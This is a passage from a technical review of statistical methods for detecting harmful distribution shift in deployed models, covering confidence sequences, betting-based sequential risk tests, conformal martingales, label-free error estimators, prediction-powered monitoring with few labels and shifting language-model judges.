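Outcomes that arrive late delay an alarm by the same amount, and they can also bias the risk estimate behind it. The model in the hospital study predicts death within 14 days. A hospital learns of a death on day 2 immediately but can't count a patient as a survivor until day 14. If it enters outcomes as they arrive, deaths are over-represented among recent patients, and a model that misses many deaths looks worse than it is. The hospital should therefore enter each patient's outcome only after the full 14 days.

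### The cost of repeated looks

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They computed an ordinary lower confidence bound for this probability, the observed share of heads minus 1.28 standard errors, at up to 100 points between toss 20 and toss 1,000. If someone checks the bound once, at a toss chosen in advance, it exceeds the true probability 10% of the time, as intended. With repeated checks, the share of sequences in which the bound has been too high at least once soon passes 10% and, under a normal approximation, is above 40% by toss 1,000.

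The simplest correction divides the 10% among the looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried halving the allowance at each look (5%, 2.5% and so on) and making it proportional to 1/i² at the i-th look. With a look every 25 tosses, the bound at toss 1,000 is about 11 points below the average with halving and 6 points below with the second rule. A single look would put it 2 points below. With halving, the gap hardly shrinks after toss 250. Both rules are wasteful because they don't account for how much data successive looks share.

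### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … for which

P(the true value lies in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − α

A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once, so the user can check it after every case and stop at any time. An ordinary 95% interval gives that guarantee only for a single sample size.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, use an explicit sequence for normally distributed data. For independent losses between 0 and 1, the same formula applies with half the width:

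average loss ± 0.85 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/α)) / t)

With 1,000 cases and α = 5%, this gives a margin of 6.5 percentage points on each side, compared with 4.3 for a Hoeffding interval that is valid only at that sample size. The ln ln(2t) term accounts for checking the interval any number of times, and grows slowly, from 2.0 at a thousand cases to 2.7 at a million.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed a sequence that is often tighter. To test whether the error rate could be m, imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that errors are more common than m. Before each case, the gambler picks a stake λ between 0 and 1/m. The outcome then multiplies the wealth by

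1 + λ × (loss − m)

If m is 15% and the stake is 1, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.85 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.85. If the true error rate is 15%, the average factor is exactly 1, and no stake gives the gambler an expected gain. The wealth is then a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.

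A wealth of 40 therefore rules out an error rate of 15%, with a 2.5% chance of a mistake. If the true rate is 25%, the wealth grows by about 3.2% per case and typically reaches 40 after about 116 cases. The lower confidence bound is the smallest m that the gambler has not yet ruled out. The gambler can also use past cases to decide how much to stake, which tightens the bound when the losses vary little. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that the classical Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of this construction.

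### The sequential risk test

Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper confidence bound U on the source risk once, from a labelled source sample. They then update a lower bound Lₜ on the target risk with each new outcome, and raise an alarm as soon as

Lₜ > U + ε

where ε is the tolerance. U is below the true source risk with probability at most δ_S, and Lₜ ever exceeds the true target risk with probability at most δ_T.

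The proof that false alarms are rare takes three lines. Suppose the shift is benign, so R(target) ≤ R(source) + ε. If both bounds hold, then at every time

Lₜ ≤ R(target) ≤ R(source) + ε ≤ U + ε

and the test raises no alarm. An alarm therefore requires one of the two bounds to fail, which has a probability of at most δ_S + δ_T over the whole life of the model.

The same proof covers covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. The test needs independent cases, a loss with a known maximum, and true outcomes for all cases or a random sample of them.

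### From source error to alarm

Suppose a model errs on 100 of 1,000 source cases, the tolerated increase in error is 5 percentage points, and the total false alarm probability is 5%, split equally between the source and target bounds. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 14.3% on the source error, so an alarm requires the lower bound on the target error to exceed 19.3%. If the model errs on 25% of target cases, the lower end of the explicit 95% confidence sequence passes 19.3% after about 1,310 cases. A hospital with 50 patients a day would see that many in 27 days, but would raise the alarm two weeks later, when the last outcomes arrive.

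Better bounds shorten the wait considerably. A gambler who knew the best fixed stake against an error rate of 19.3% would typically need only about 380 cases. Increasing the source sample to 10,000 cases also helps, because it lowers the limit to 16.4%, which even the explicit sequence passes after about 560 cases.

With only 1,000 source cases, some harmful shifts will probably never trigger an alarm. For example, a target error of 18% exceeds the tolerance but is below the 19.3% limit, which no amount of target data changes.

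The same problem affects Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation of label shift between two overlapping classes. They used 1,000 source cases, up to 2,000 target cases and a tolerance of 5 points, and ran the test 250 times for each of 20 class mixtures. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses detected more harmful shifts than Hoeffding's bounds, and detected them sooner. Betting bounds did best. But even these better bounds added about 2.5 points to the source error of 12.7%, so with the 5-point tolerance the limit was about 20.2% instead of 17.7%. The test therefore can't reliably detect a harmful shift until class 1 makes up about 53% of target cases, however many arrive, although the shift becomes harmful at 44%.

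### Gradual drift

Until now, the target risk has been a single number. If the data keep drifting, each case has its own risk, so Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk, the average over all target cases so far. The explicit sequence above remains valid for this average. For drifting data, they use the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound, which is also valid and adapts to the variance but requires numerical computation.

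The betting bound no longer holds for the running risk, because the gambler can raise the stakes when errors become more common. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 1,000 cases and then 25% for 500. The running risk is only 11.7%, but a gambler who raises the stakes after the change will soon conclude that it exceeds 15%. That alarm would be wrong about the running risk, though useful to the hospital. The test's guarantee still holds for the hypothesis that the risk has never exceeded the limit for any case, because every bet against the limit is then fair or unfavourable.

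In a drift simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas raised the share of class 1 from 25% to 85% in steps of 10 points, one every 200 cases. The test consistently detected the harmful rise in the running risk, which is the average error so far. But this average does not exceed the limit of 17.7% until about case 945, although the current error exceeds it from case 401.

### After a long good period

This lag is proportional to how long the model performed well before it got worse. Suppose a model errs on 10% of its first 100,000 cases and on 25% afterwards. The running average passes 15% only after another 50,000 cases, and passes the alarm limit of 19.3% only after more than 160,000. Shekhar and Ramdas show that a detector with no tolerance, which looks for any change in the average, does somewhat better, because its delay grows roughly with the square root of the length of the good period.

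One solution is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. The test that starts at the change includes only bad cases. With so many tests, a false alarm is eventually certain, so the guarantee is instead about the average run length, which is the expected number of cases before a false alarm. In 1971, Lorden proved that the average run length is at least 1/δ if each test has a false alarm probability of at most δ.

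A hospital that sees 50 patients a day and accepts one false alarm a year needs an average run length of 18,250 cases. If it sets the target bound at the stricter level this requires and keeps the same source bound as before, the explicit sequence detects the rise to 25% after about 2,300 cases.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, warn that a long average run length does not rule out early false alarms, because a few very long runs can raise the average. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, simulated a restarting detector designed for an average run length of a million cases. The actual average was 1.125 million, but a quarter of the false alarms came within the first 320,000 cases.

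Shekhar and Ramdas propose another solution that uses two confidence sequences. The forward sequence starts at the first case, as usual. The backward sequence starts at the latest case and works back, so its first intervals depend only on recent cases. The detector raises an alarm when no single value fits all the intervals from both sequences. To detect only increases in the loss, it compares upper bounds from the forward sequence with lower bounds from the backward one.

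If each sequence has an error probability of α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, or about 500 for α = 0.1%. Provided the forward sequence is correct up to the change, the expected delay is at most

3u / (1 − α)

where u is the number of new cases at which the widths of the two sequences add up to less than the size of the change. A longer good period narrows the forward sequence, so it no longer adds to the delay. In one simulated run, the mean of normally distributed data with variance 1 rose from 0 to 0.4 after 800 cases, and the detector raised an alarm at case 1,264.

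The one-sided version tests for any increase in the loss, so a user who tolerates small increases has to add a margin to the comparison. It also takes its reference from the deployment data, so there is no change to detect if the model fails from the first day. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test would still detect that failure because it compares the risk in deployment with the source risk.

### Conformal test martingales

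Vovk and colleagues also use betting, but they bet against the hypothesis that the data have not changed at all. Their method has three steps:

1. It gives each case a score, such as the true outcome minus the prediction.
2. It ranks each new score among all the scores so far and converts the rank to a p-value between 0 and 1. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, these p-values are independent and evenly spread.
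3. A gambler bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. The gambler's wealth, called a conformal test martingale, triggers an alarm when it reaches 100, which has a probability of at most 1% if nothing has changed.

Vovk and colleagues trained several models to rate white wines and then switched to red ones, which made the predictions clearly worse. The median delay before an alarm was 55 wines for a neural network scored by its signed errors, and 720 for a support vector model scored by the size of its errors. The fastest alarm came after 29 wines, but it was based on a score that measured only how far a wine's chemical properties were from those of the training wines, so it would have come just as quickly if the model had rated red wines perfectly.

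Basing the scores on errors does not make the alarm specific to harmful shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas used a score that falls when the classifier does badly, and simulated two slow drifts in the class frequencies. One kept the error at or below about 18%, while the other started near 19% and rose to almost 29%. The martingales behaved similarly in both, because they compare new cases with earlier ones and not with an acceptable error rate. They also stop growing after a while, once the earlier cases include enough of the changed data that new cases no longer look unusual.

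Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that the martingales missed a harmful shift that was present from the first case. This comparison is unfair to Vovk and colleagues, who first run the martingales on about 1,000 source cases. When the martingales were first run on 100 source cases, some detected the shift, but most did not.

Long good periods are a problem for this method too, because the gambler keeps losing money while nothing changes. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median wealth after a million unchanged cases was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. They therefore compare the current wealth with its earlier values, so that a recent rise can trigger an alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the basic alarm's delay can grow in proportion to the length of the good period, and that even the versions with this comparison can be slow.

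Their own method starts a new bet at every case and divides the initial wealth among these bets, giving later ones less. After T good cases, a new bet starts with roughly 1/T of the wealth, so it has to grow by an extra factor of about T, which takes a number of additional cases proportional to log T. In one simulation, this cut the delay by a factor of up to about 350. The faster alarm still responds to any change, including benign ones.

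### WATCH

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, changed the hypothesis so that the inputs may shift. WATCH monitors a model that gives a prediction set or interval, which should contain the true outcome 90% of the time, for example. It starts as an ordinary conformal test martingale. A second martingale watches only the inputs, and when it detects a change, WATCH begins to adapt:

1. A classifier learns to tell new inputs from earlier ones, which gives an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become.
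2. WATCH weights the earlier scores by these estimates. If a kind of patient has become twice as common, the earlier scores of such patients count double.
3. It ranks each new score against the weighted scores, and the gambler bets on the resulting p-values.

An alarm is then evidence that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, or that the weights describe the new inputs poorly. Prinster and colleagues diagnose a concept shift if only the main martingale raises an alarm, and a covariate shift too extreme to adapt to if both do.

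On medical expenditure data with a benign covariate shift, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though the prediction intervals contained the true outcome more often than before the shift. WATCH narrowed the intervals and raised no alarm. On CIFAR-10 photographs, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm when just under half the images were mildly brightened, but both methods did when 70% were severely brightened.

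Prinster and colleagues also compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test on concept shifts. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm. In the first two columns of numbers, both methods limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. In the last two, they use restarts with an average run length of 20,000.

| Dataset | WATCH | Risk test | WATCH, restarted | Risk test, restarted |
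|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical expenditure** | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| **Bike sharing** | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| **Superconductors** | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, WATCH detects changes at least three times as fast as the risk test, but with restarts its advantage is clear only on the superconductor data. WATCH also needs much less computation. With restarts, it ran in under a second, while the risk test took between 82 and 216 seconds. However, the risk test ran with a tolerance of zero, so the comparison does not show how well the two methods balance fast detection against avoiding alarms for small, acceptable increases in risk.

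The false alarm guarantee holds only if the weights are exact. In one simulation, a logistic regression could not separate the old inputs from the new ones, and the resulting poor weights led to an alarm even though the intervals contained the outcome more often than before. After adaptation begins, WATCH compares every new case with the same set of earlier cases, so the p-values are no longer independent. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then requires either a new comparison set for each case or one large enough to represent the source scores perfectly.

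WATCH also defines harm differently from the risk test. In the example with three patient groups, the smaller shift raises the risk from 7.5% to 10%, but because it is a covariate shift, WATCH is designed not to raise an alarm if it estimates the new mix of patients correctly. It can enlarge the prediction sets to keep their coverage at 90%, but a doctor who acts on the single most likely outcome will make a third more errors, an increase that only a test of the risk itself is designed to detect.

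## Can continuous tracking work with few or no labels?

A hospital that learns outcomes late, or for only a few patients, can't run Podkopaev and Ramdas's test on every case. It can replace the missing outcomes with an error estimator, a second model that predicts the deployed model's loss on each input. Developers train the estimator on labelled source cases that the deployed model did not train on. Amoukou and colleagues argue that estimating errors can be easier than the original task, because the estimator only has to recognize the kinds of input where the model performs poorly.

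### Why plugging in the estimates fails

The simplest method, the plug-in, feeds the estimated losses into the sequential test as if they were true losses. As data accumulates, the confidence sequence narrows around the average estimate, even if that average differs from the true risk.

An estimator can be right on average for the source data and still be wrong after a shift. In the earlier example, three patient groups have error rates of 5%, 5% and 30%, and the source risk is 7.5%. A weak estimator tends to predict values close to the average, say 7% for groups 1 and 2 and 12% for group 3. These predictions also average 7.5% on the source data. When group 3's share of patients doubles, the true risk rises to 10% but the average estimate rises only to 8%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the plug-in will almost certainly miss this harmful shift, however long it runs.

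The plug-in can also raise needless alarms. Suppose the estimator predicts 1%, 10% and 30% for the three groups, which again average 7.5% on the source data. The larger shift in the example moves patients from group 1 to group 2 and does no harm, but the average estimate rises to 10.2%.

### Tracking the share of high-error inputs

Amoukou and colleagues use the estimator only to separate high errors from low ones. The weak estimator in the first example could still do this, because it ranks group 3 above the others. Their method has five steps:

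1. Half of the labelled calibration data trains the error estimator. The rest serves to choose thresholds.
2. The method chooses two thresholds together. One divides the true losses into high and low. The other applies to the estimates, and the method flags every input whose estimate exceeds it. A search over many pairs keeps those for which less than 20% of the flagged cases have low errors, then picks the pair that flags the largest share of the high-error cases.
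3. In use, the method tracks the share of target inputs that it flags.
4. It subtracts the share of source cases that it flagged wrongly, along with an allowance for sampling error. The result is a lower bound on the share of high-error target cases, valid at all times.
5. It raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the share of high-error source cases by more than the tolerance.

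The lower bound follows from

high-error share ≥ share flagged with high error = share flagged − share flagged wrongly

Without outcomes, only the last term is unknown. The method replaces it with its value from the source data. This is safe if wrong flags do not become more common after deployment, which is the method's central assumption.

The 20% limit on wrong flags makes the method awkward for the 0-or-1 loss. To stay below the limit, the estimator would have to find cases where the model is wrong more than 80% of the time. If it could do that for a two-class model, the developers could reverse the model's predictions in those cases. A loss on a continuous scale, such as the error in a predicted house price, suits the method better.

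The method also changes the definition of harm to one based on the share of cases whose loss exceeds a threshold chosen in the search. It can therefore miss a rise in risk when errors already above that threshold grow larger.

### A shift that breaks the assumption

Suppose 20% of source cases have high errors. The estimator correctly flags 12% of all cases, misses the other 8%, and wrongly flags a further 2%. The table shows three possible shifts, ignoring sampling error. Entries are percentages of all cases.

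| | Source data | Wrong flags multiply | Flagged cases double | Missed errors multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, high error** | 12 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| **Flagged, low error** | 2 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| **Not flagged, high error** | 8 | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| **Not flagged, low error** | 78 | 60 | 65 | 66 |
| **True high-error share** | 20 | 20 | 31 | 32 |
| **Lower bound (share flagged − 2)** | 12 | 30 | 26 | 12 |

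Wrong flags could become more common if, for example, a common new drug causes an unusual blood value and the estimator flags patients who have it, even though the model predicts well for them. The high-error share stays at 20%, but its supposed lower bound rises to 30%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 25%, so the method raises a false alarm.

Amoukou and colleagues argue that wrong flags would increase greatly only if a shift targeted the rare cases with low errors and high estimates. But the assumption concerns wrong flags as a share of all cases, and that share also doubles if every flagged kind of patient becomes twice as common. The 26% bound still holds in that case because it leaves out the errors that the estimator misses. But if those missed errors become more common, the method doesn't detect the change.

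In the experiments, the assumption held in only about half of cases, but violations were often smaller than 1 percentage point, so the resulting bounds were seldom far off.

### The more sensitive test

Even when the assumption holds, the test has little power, because it compares the errors it can flag in the target data with all the high errors in the source data. In the example, the flagged share has to rise from 14% to above 27% before the test can raise an alarm. Amoukou and colleagues therefore propose another test, which compares flagged high errors in the target data with only the flagged high errors in the source data (12% in the example).

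The arithmetic of this test is simpler than it looks. It raises an alarm if

(target share flagged − source share flagged wrongly) − source share flagged correctly > tolerance + sampling allowances

The two source terms add up to the share of source inputs that the estimator flags, so the test only checks whether the estimator now flags a larger share. In the example, the test can raise an alarm once that share passes 19%. It works like a one-sided version of margin density, with a learned estimator in place of the classifier's own uncertainty.

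The more sensitive test has a weaker guarantee, which covers only the share of cases that are both flagged and high-error. If high-error cases stay at 20% of all cases, but the share that is both high-error and flagged rises from 12% to 18%, the test can raise an alarm without violating its guarantee, although the model is no worse. The main results of Amoukou and colleagues all come from this more sensitive test. The original test detected no shift in the California house price data.

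### Results on tabular and census data

Amoukou and colleagues created harmful shifts in four tabular datasets. They removed most or all of one kind of case, such as 80% of the cases above a feature's median, trained random forests on the rest, and then gradually brought the removed cases back. They also used natural shifts in US census data, training an income model for each state on 2014 data and applying it to other states and to years up to 2018. In the table, the false discovery proportion is the share of alarms raised without a harmful shift.

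| | Power | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic shifts, flagged share** | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| **Synthetic shifts, plug-in** | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| **Census shifts, flagged share** | 0.48 | 0.019 |
| **Census shifts, plug-in** | 0.01 | 0.19 |

These error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variance in the losses on the synthetic shifts, so the results support the idea that a rough ranking can be enough. The census result is the stronger evidence, because the shifts are natural and the plug-in detected almost none of them. The method also raised alarms sooner on the census data, on average about 430 cases after the change, compared with about 1,650 for the plug-in's few alarms.

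More than half of the harmful census shifts still went undetected. Some of these may have been trivial, because the tolerance was zero and any increase in error counted as harmful. But the zero tolerance also makes the false discovery proportion look better. An alarm about a 1-point increase in error counts as correct in this experiment, though a user who accepts 5 extra points would find it needless.

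Another problem with the synthetic comparison is that each method's alarms were judged against those of the same method with true labels, so the two methods had different lists of harmful shifts. Of about 7,300 shifts, roughly 3,000 counted as harmful for the flagged-share test and 1,200 for the plug-in. A method with more harmful shifts to find will have a lower false discovery proportion even if it is no better at ignoring benign ones. Applying the average figures to all the shifts gives an alarm rate on benign shifts of roughly 7% for the flagged-share test and 9% for the plug-in, a much smaller gap than between their false discovery proportions of 0.11 and 0.41.

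Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with the Detectron on health survey data. With about 8,600 target cases, the Detectron had a power of 0.98 and a false discovery proportion of 0.60, while their method had 0.74 and 0.04. We can learn little from this comparison about how the Detectron responds to benign shifts, because the Detectron also raised an alarm on 66% of samples of 100 cases drawn before any shift began. A correctly calibrated Detectron would do so about 5% of the time, so its reference data probably did not match the unshifted target data.

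### Models that adapt themselves

Some deployed models keep adjusting their parameters to unlabelled target data, which is known as test-time adaptation. TENT, a common method, makes small changes that increase the model's confidence in its predictions on each new batch. Adaptation can keep a model accurate for longer, but it can also ruin the model. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that compares the average risk of all the successive versions of the model with the original model's risk on the source data.

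The monitor flags an input when the model's uncertainty, one minus its highest class probability, exceeds a threshold, so it needs no error estimator. Adapting the model with TENT lowers its uncertainty whether or not the model improves, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer inputs. After each adaptation, the monitor therefore runs the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source cases and chooses the threshold that best separates right from wrong predictions.

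The lower bound is again the share flagged minus the source share of wrong flags. For the simple loss, this bounds the error rate. Schirmer and colleagues also weaken the assumption to let wrong flags become more common, as long as the increase is no larger than the share of errors that the monitor misses. In the table of shifts above, doubling the flagged cases now satisfies the assumption, because wrong flags rise by 2 points and the monitor misses 7 points of errors. Multiplying the wrong flags still violates it. For the simple loss, the weaker assumption holds exactly when the bound is valid, as in DIS².

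The monitor was tested with several adaptation methods, a tolerance of 5 points and a permitted false alarm probability of 20%. On ImageNet photographs with severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. It also detected the harmful shift in a collection of yearbook portraits. On satellite images from later years, the error rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance, so the monitor raised no alarm. This is a useful test of a benign shift because both the data and the error had changed.

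The plug-in missed the harmful yearbook shift with every adaptation method, and with one method it also raised a false alarm on unchanged photographs. The high-error bound of Amoukou and colleagues also did poorly, and its assumption failed in nearly every setting, but they designed it for models that do not change.

Schirmer and colleagues made TENT adapt much too fast, until the model collapsed and assigned every image to one class. The monitor also detected this collapse, even though it relies on the model's own uncertainty. It probably worked because a collapsed model also gets nearly all the labelled source cases wrong, so the recalculated threshold flags almost everything.

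This advantage disappears if the model stays the same, because the threshold then stays the same too. The assumption failed throughout the test for the unadapted model on severely noisy photographs. Uncertainty was also a poor signal for methods that adapt only the model's last layer, and the monitor missed severe shifts with those methods. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class prototype (a typical point for each class) gave tighter bounds. But a user would need target labels to discover that uncertainty had failed as a signal.

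### Correcting the estimates with a few labels

Zhang and colleagues remove the need for such assumptions by collecting a few true outcomes. Their method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, uses a predictor to supply synthetic labels, guesses at the true outcomes. At each step it receives a small labelled batch and a larger unlabelled one, and estimates the current risk as

η × (average synthetic loss, unlabelled batch) + average of (true loss − η × synthetic loss), labelled batch

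The synthetic loss compares the deployed model's prediction with the synthetic label. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the predictor. Suppose the true error rate is 10%, but the error rate measured against synthetic labels is 6%. With η = 1, the unlabelled batch contributes 6% on average and the labelled batch contributes 10% − 6% = 4%, so the total is the correct 10%. The predictor's bias cancels out, whatever its size, as long as both batches come from the same distribution.

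A sequential test like those in the previous section then compares the running average of these estimates with an upper bound on the source risk. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level for any kind of shift and any predictor, however inaccurate. This guarantee requires the labelled cases to be independent and representative of the current target data, so a hospital that labels only patients who return for a second visit would lose it.

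A good predictor makes the estimate less noisy. The best η is approximately the covariance of the true and synthetic losses divided by the variance of the synthetic loss, and slightly less if the unlabelled batch is small. The method estimates the best η from the last 60 steps, so a useless predictor soon gets little weight.

Suppose the true and synthetic error rates are both 20%, the two losses have a correlation of 0.8, and each step brings 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. The best η is 0.75, which cuts the variance of the estimate by 60%. But the estimate can range from −0.75 to 1.75 instead of from 0 to 1, which widens the confidence sequence. By Zhang and colleagues' approximate delay formula, with the confidence sequence optimised for each method, an error rate 2 points above the alarm limit takes about 770 labels to detect, compared with 1,390 for true labels alone. For an error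 rate 10 points above the limit, the numbers are 68 and 72. The method therefore helps most with small increases in risk, which take the most labels to detect.

The savings in the experiments were modest. All of them used 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step:

- On CIFAR-10 photographs with increasing noise, the running risk passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with step 800 for true labels alone, a saving of about 40 labels.
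- On questions for a small language model that became harder after step 200, the risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530. With GPT-4.1 supplying the synthetic labels, it came at step 450.

The deployed model can also serve as its own predictor, but not with the simple loss, which would always be zero because the model's answers would be compared with themselves. With a squared loss on its probabilities, the alarm on the noisy photographs came at about step 760 instead of 790.

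In the experiment with increasing noise, the label-free monitor of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm. This contradicts their own results less than it seems to, because the noise was milder than in their experiments and the deployed model did not adapt, which is the setting where their threshold calibration works worst.

When labels arrive only at some steps, Zhang and colleagues use the label-free bound at the others. The guarantee is then no longer unconditional, because it depends on that bound's assumption at the unlabeled steps.

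### Letting the inputs decide when to buy labels

*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses unlabelled inputs only to decide when to request labels. The monitor compares recent blocks of inputs with the source data and, if a block looks unusual, requests every label in the next block. The monitor raises an alarm based only on a betting test on the requested labels, so a change in the inputs cannot cause an alarm by itself.

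The trigger saves time because a monitor that labels 1% of cases at regular intervals may wait 99 cases after a change for its next label. Cao proves that any rule based only on past labels has a worst-case delay of at least roughly 1/b cases, where b is the share of cases it may label. This delay adds to the time needed to gather evidence even if every case were labeled.

A census experiment shows why the alarm should depend on labels. The inputs to an income model trained in California shifted by similar amounts in both Washington, DC and South Dakota, but the model's error fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota, above the limit of about 20%. Across three harmful shifts on this task, the input-triggered monitor needed about 1,060 to 2,230 cases to raise an alarm. The fastest of three rules based on past labels took 3.4 to 3.6 times as long with a budget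 of 1%, and 12 to 13 times as long with a budget of 0.2%.

The trigger stays within its labelling budget only while the inputs look like source data. In Washington, where the shift was benign, it requested about 99.8% of the labels. A benign shift therefore no longer causes needless alarms, but it can use up a year's labelling budget. The trigger also fails when errors increase without a change in the inputs. On a task predicting travel times, with a budget of 0.2%, it missed such an increase in all 500 runs. A version that also regularly samples labels detected the increase in 451 runs, but slowly.

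### Labels, assumptions and guarantees

All the methods in the table need labelled source data to set a limit or choose thresholds. The last column shows which quantity must stay within its limit for the false alarm guarantee to apply.

| Method | True outcomes needed in use | Main assumption | Guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled test (Podkopaev and Ramdas)** | All cases or a random sample | Independent cases | Running risk |
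| **Plug-in** | None | Estimates stay correct on average | No guarantee |
| **High-error test (Amoukou and colleagues)** | None | Wrong flags do not become more common | Share of high-error cases |
| **Flagged-share test (Amoukou and colleagues)** | None | Wrong flags do not become more common | Share of flagged high-error cases |
| **Uncertainty monitor (Schirmer and colleagues)** | None | Wrong flags increase by no more than the missed errors | Running risk |
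| **Prediction-powered monitor (Zhang and colleagues)** | A small representative sample at each step | Independent cases | Running risk |
| **Input-triggered labels (Cao)** | Few at first, nearly all after an input shift | Purchased labels reflect the current risk | Current risk |

The label-free guarantees depend on assumptions that a team can check only with target labels. A team that can get these labels should usually use them in the prediction-powered monitor, where they improve the estimate and remove the need for those assumptions.

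### Language models and changing judges

Companies often use one language model, a judge, to score another's answers. The judge can supply synthetic labels for a prediction-powered monitor while people score a small sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* and *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, both from 2026, also use the judge to choose which answers people score.

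If a judge replaces people as the source of true outcomes, a change in the judge can look like a change in the product. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers a monitor in which a cheap judge scores every answer and a stronger judge scores a sample. The stronger judge's provider may update it without notice, so the monitor regularly has the stronger judge score a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Changes in the product cannot affect these anchor answers, so a change in their scores points to a change in the judge.

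In all 60 runs, the monitor classified an unannounced version change as a change in the judge. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. The monitor cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every answer, or 21% in a less sensitive mode.

Li's rule attributes a product alarm to a change in the judge whenever the anchor alarm comes before it or soon after it. The team may therefore overlook a real problem if the product deteriorates at the same time as the judge changes. The anchors also can't reveal a change that affects only kinds of answers missing from the anchor set.

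In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) moved from tracking a model's average risk to stopping individual bad answers. Their monitor interrupts an answer when a safety or correctness score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using labelled answers from the same distribution as the answers in deployment, so a shift can invalidate the guarantee on false alarms.

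Their results also suggest that a language model's own confidence is a weak substitute for labels. On mathematics problems, with a permitted false alarm rate of about 30%, a separate model trained to check reasoning steps caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the answering model's word probabilities caught only about half.

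## Which harm can no label-free monitor see?

No label-free monitor can detect harm that occurs when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same. Label-free monitors also often miss harm because of a weak critic or a poor error estimator, which a better design might fix.

### Why the limit holds

A label-free monitor computes a statistic from the source data, the target inputs, the model's predictions and perhaps some random numbers. It raises an alarm if the statistic passes a threshold. Suppose a concept shift leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. The proof that the monitor can't detect this shift has three steps:

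1. The target inputs have the same distribution as if nothing had changed.
2. The model computes its predictions from the inputs alone, so the predictions keep their distribution too.
3. The source data date from before the shift. Everything that goes into the statistic therefore has the same distribution as before, and so does the statistic itself.

It follows that

P(alarm after the shift) = P(alarm if nothing has changed) = false alarm rate

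When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs doesn't, a label-free monitor with a 5% false alarm rate detects even the most damaging shift only 5% of the time, and more unlabeled data doesn't help. This limit applies to critics, Shapley values and learned error estimators as well as simple two-sample tests. It can be avoided only if information about the new outcomes reaches the monitor, for example because developers have retrained the model on them.

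Imagine two hospitals whose patients have identical test results and so receive identical predictions. At the first, the model errs on 10% of patients. At the second, a tenth of the patients have the opposite outcome to their counterparts at the first. The model's error at the second hospital is 20% if it was right about all of those counterparts, and zero if it was wrong about all of them. A monitor that receives only inputs and predictions has the same data at both hospitals.

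### When the inputs change too

A change in the inputs can trigger an alarm, but it doesn't reveal the error rate. Without any assumption about the outcomes, any error rate from 0% to 100% is consistent with the unlabelled data, because the model might be right about every target case or wrong about every one.

Even two ordinary assumptions can give opposite verdicts. Take the earlier example of two overlapping classes centred at −1 and +1. Class 1 makes up a quarter of the source data, and a shift is harmful if the error passes 17.7%. Suppose the target inputs now look like an equal mixture of the two clouds. There are two simple explanations:

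- Under label shift, class 1 has grown to half of the cases. The error is 19.3%, so the shift is harmful.
- Under covariate shift, inputs on the right have become more common, but each input has the same outcome probabilities as before. The error is 15.4%, so the shift is benign.

The label-shift and covariate-shift explanations differ only in the outcomes. For example, the model predicts class 0 at a horizontal position of 0.3, where 65% of cases belong to class 1 under label shift and 38% under covariate shift.

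In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use a pair of clouds like these to show that no method can estimate the error correctly under both covariate shift and label shift. They also prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be worked out only if the assumptions leave one possible relation between input and outcome in the target data. If two relations remain possible, a classifier that predicts class 1 exactly where class 1 is more likely under the first relation than under the second will have a different error under each.

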